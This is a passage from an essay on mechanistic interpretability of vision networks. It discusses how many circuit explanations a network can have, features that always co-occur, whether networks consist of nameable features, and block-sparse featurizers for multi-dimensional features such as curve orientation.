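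The other search started from two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates. For each algorithm, the researchers looked for groups of units that could hold the intermediate results, then used activation patching to check whether the output changed as it should if the network were using that algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so these tests could not show which algorithm the network was using, or where.

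Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one circuit description. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, but using more than four gates had no clear further effect. Méloux and colleagues also trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

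These counts probably exaggerate the difficulty for a well-studied image feature. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so a description has few cases to match. A description of a curve detector has to match the unit's responses to curves of many orientations and sizes, and most wrong descriptions would fail for some of those curves. The 85 circuits must also overlap heavily, since the network has only six hidden units. However, image classifiers are vastly larger than these networks, and nobody has shown that the problem disappears as networks grow.

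Research on language models suggests that a model can have more than one causal explanation, but studies differ on how much this matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found structurally different circuits that carry out the same function in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. If that is typical, the choice between them may be harmless. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and obtained circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons and found that alternative circuits were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and less common when it had high confidence. If image classifiers behave similarly, images classified with high confidence would be a better place to look for a single explanation than those classified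 with low confidence.

The scores researchers use to choose between circuits can also be misleading. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) constructed pairs of circuits of equal size in which the one that reproduced the model's behaviour less well got the better standard faithfulness score. This is a fault in the score that a better one could presumably fix.

Even better tests would not rule out all but one explanation, because explanations can be given at different levels of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that every circuit is trivially an explanation of itself, and that choosing different high-level variables produces different explanations of the same circuit. It proposes asking whether two explanations are equivalent, instead of expecting only one.

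Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies to their result. A pragmatist can accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and allows people to control it. Physicists accept something similar with Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Someone who wants a single explanation could set stricter requirements, such as accounting for all of the network's internal states and justifying whatever is left out. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation was not enough to single one out.

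The pragmatic reply seems right for many purposes. If two accounts predict the same change in the score for oolitic packstone when someone erases the scale bar, a geologist doesn't need to choose between them. However, accounts that agree on every test so far may differ on the next kind of image. Non-identifiability means that reproducing the output, or passing a few interventions, isn't enough to single out one explanation. It doesn't rule out a full account, but that account may have to include redundant pathways and state its level of detail.

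### Cues that always occur together

Even a unit with a single trigger can be hard to name. In microscope photographs of ooids, a rounded outline and concentric rings nearly always appear together, so a network has little reason to represent them separately. Elhage and colleagues found that when two features always occurred together and the toy network had room for only one, it stored their sum and discarded their difference:

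stored = (a + b) / √2

discarded = (a − b) / √2

Suppose a is the strength of the outline and b the strength of the rings. An ooid with a = 1 and b = 1 gives an activation of 1.41, and so does a disc with an outline twice as strong and no rings. A disc with an ordinary outline and no rings gives 0.71. "Outline detector" and "ring detector" are therefore both wrong names for this unit, and "ooid detector" doesn't explain its response to the disc with the strong outline. The formula is right, and drawn test images would reveal it, much as cue-conflict images separate texture from shape. In cases like this one, cues that occur together make the correct explanation harder to find but don't prevent finding it.

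Identifying one causal explanation is harder when the cues can't be separated without creating images unlike any the network was trained on. The network will still respond definitely to such an image, but training never rewarded or corrected that response, and another network with the same accuracy might respond differently. If a unit in one network fires for rings without an outline and its counterpart in the other doesn't, the difference may be an accident of training that doesn't affect how either network classifies real rocks.

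Olah and colleagues raise a related worry about claims that different networks learn the same features. A detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies could have highly correlated activations on photographs, even though they detect importantly different things. Photographs of shaved dogs and fur coats would separate them. It is much less obvious which images would separate detectors of the subtle differences between fly synapses.

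When cues co-occur, a feature may have no uniquely correct name. It is probably best, then, to report what the unit does over a stated range of images, including edited ones, rather than give it a single name. A complete description of how the network responds is still possible, because anyone can check its response to any given image.

### Do networks consist of nameable features?

All of this assumes that there are features to find, but Elhage and colleagues have no definition of a feature that fully satisfies them. Counting any function of the input as a feature would include odd mixtures such as "cat plus car", while counting only properties that people understand would exclude those that networks use but people don't yet understand. They tentatively prefer to define a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, though they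 acknowledge that this is slightly circular.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the view that trained networks contain explanations which researchers can extract. They note that networks perform well on unseen images, and argue that this requires having learned regularities in the training data, which make a shorter description possible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that the steps by which a network turns an image into an answer are already an implicit explanation of that answer.

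Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation explanatorily faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network and its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. By this standard, both descriptions of the unit in the XOR example are incomplete, because neither "AND" nor "OR" predicts the differences between activations of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.2. Researchers still have to choose how closely the steps must match.

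A network may contain an explanation that people cannot understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They argue that the whole project is intractable without this assumption. They also accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb, and that the best explanation depends on who wants it and why. For example, someone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are directions and that few are active at once.

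Sceptics accept that many features are directions with recognisable meanings, but doubt the much stronger claim that a long enough list of them would describe everything a network does. Finding more examples doesn't establish that claim, because researchers tend to find the kind of thing their methods look for.

Sceptics argue that there may be no natural list of features. Suppose that a network represents red, green and blue circles, triangles and squares by adding a direction for the colour to a direction for the shape. Six features describe this completely, one for each colour and each shape, but so do nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle". A sparse autoencoder with room for nine features may well learn the combinations, because each picture then needs only one active feature instead of two. The longer list would hide that the network represents colour and shape separately.

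Some of what a network can do may not correspond to any feature. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished knowledge that a system stores explicitly from knowledge that is only tacit in how it behaves. For example, a chess program may play as though it knew that knights are useful in crowded positions, even though no part of it represents that rule. Every system must have some tacit knowledge, because even an explicitly stored rule needs machinery to apply it. An intermediate result may also have a clear role in a computation without describing anything in the image, like a counter in a computer program.

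Some evidence suggests that examining individual channels can fail to reveal what an image classifier's output depends on. Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, converted single channels near the end of four convolutional networks back into images. Each channel retained the layout of the whole scene, including the background. The result concentrated on the object only when Shu added the channels together using the classifier's positive and negative weights. The conversion method itself may contribute to this pattern, but the result illustrates that a class score can depend on cancellation among channels that look uninformative individually.

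I find the sceptics convincing on the strong claim, but their argument threatens a full account less than it may seem to. If part of a network has no nameable features, we can still explain that part by its function, as we would explain a counter in a program. This would undermine the plan of listing features first and working out the circuits later. A full account that people can understand would be impossible only if the Principle of Explanatory Optimism failed for that network, and no one has proved or refuted the principle for image classifiers.

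### Features with several dimensions

A middle position keeps the idea of separate features but drops the assumption that each is a single direction. The orientation of a curve, for instance, is naturally a position on a circle, and a circle needs at least two dimensions. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, designed block-sparse featurizers to find such features. These resemble sparse autoencoders, but they rewrite a layer's activations as

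x ≈ Σ_g z_g · D_g

where each D_g is a block of several directions and z_g is a list of numbers that gives a position within the block. Only a few blocks may be active at once, but an active block can use all of its directions. The length of z_g indicates how strongly the feature is present, and its direction indicates which variant it is.

Fel and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data built from known lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. A single block recovered 93–97% of the variance in a shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder, which broke the shapes into pieces.

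Fel and colleagues then applied it to DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Blocks described its activations in fewer bits than single directions, and blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. Part of the saving comes from having fewer active components to identify. Specifying which 2 of 1,000 blocks are active takes about 19 bits, while specifying which 6 of 3,000 directions are active takes about 60. When they allowed blocks of up to 16 dimensions, the average block still used only about three.

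InceptionV1's curve detectors are the most interesting case because so much was already known about them. One block stayed active for drawn curves at every orientation, whereas the ten units and Gorton's autoencoder features each cover only some orientations. Within the block, activity varied with orientation in several regular patterns. The strongest accounts for 59% of the variance and repeats every 360 degrees. The next accounts for 18% and repeats every 180 degrees, so it doesn't distinguish an arch from the same arch upside down. A third accounts for 12% and repeats every 120 degrees. Fel, Kowal and Byun suggest in a less technical account, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, that the second pattern explains why some families of curve units respond again after half a turn.

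The earlier account of the ten units can still be right, because the ReLU acts on each unit separately. The units therefore matter to how the network computes, whatever shape their joint activity forms. But the block better summarizes what the layer represents about curves. Researchers could test whether later layers use the block as a whole by rotating the activity within it and checking whether the units for circles and spirals respond as if the curve had turned.

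*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) reports an independent test of the method on artificial data. Blocks recovered 77% of the variance, compared with 36% for single autoencoder directions. Grouping the autoencoder's directions afterwards raised its figure to as much as 65%, but only to 59% when features tended to occur together. This co-occurrence did not affect the blocks' result.

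But the method doesn't determine which features are real. On the same data, some shapes split across two blocks in one training run and occupied a single block in another, even when there were exactly as many blocks as shapes. Jerpelea and Ananthram also saw a single block combine up to three unrelated one-dimensional features. If this happens in DINOv3, some of its three-dimensional "concepts" may be several simple features that share a block.

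The method was also trained on DINOv3 and CLIP, where most features were split across blocks, and removing blocks had a visible effect only when quite a few were removed at once. For curves, a feature with several dimensions shortens the explanation, since one circle replaces a long list of orientations. For most other features, researchers would still have to work out which blocks belong together before they could trace the weights.
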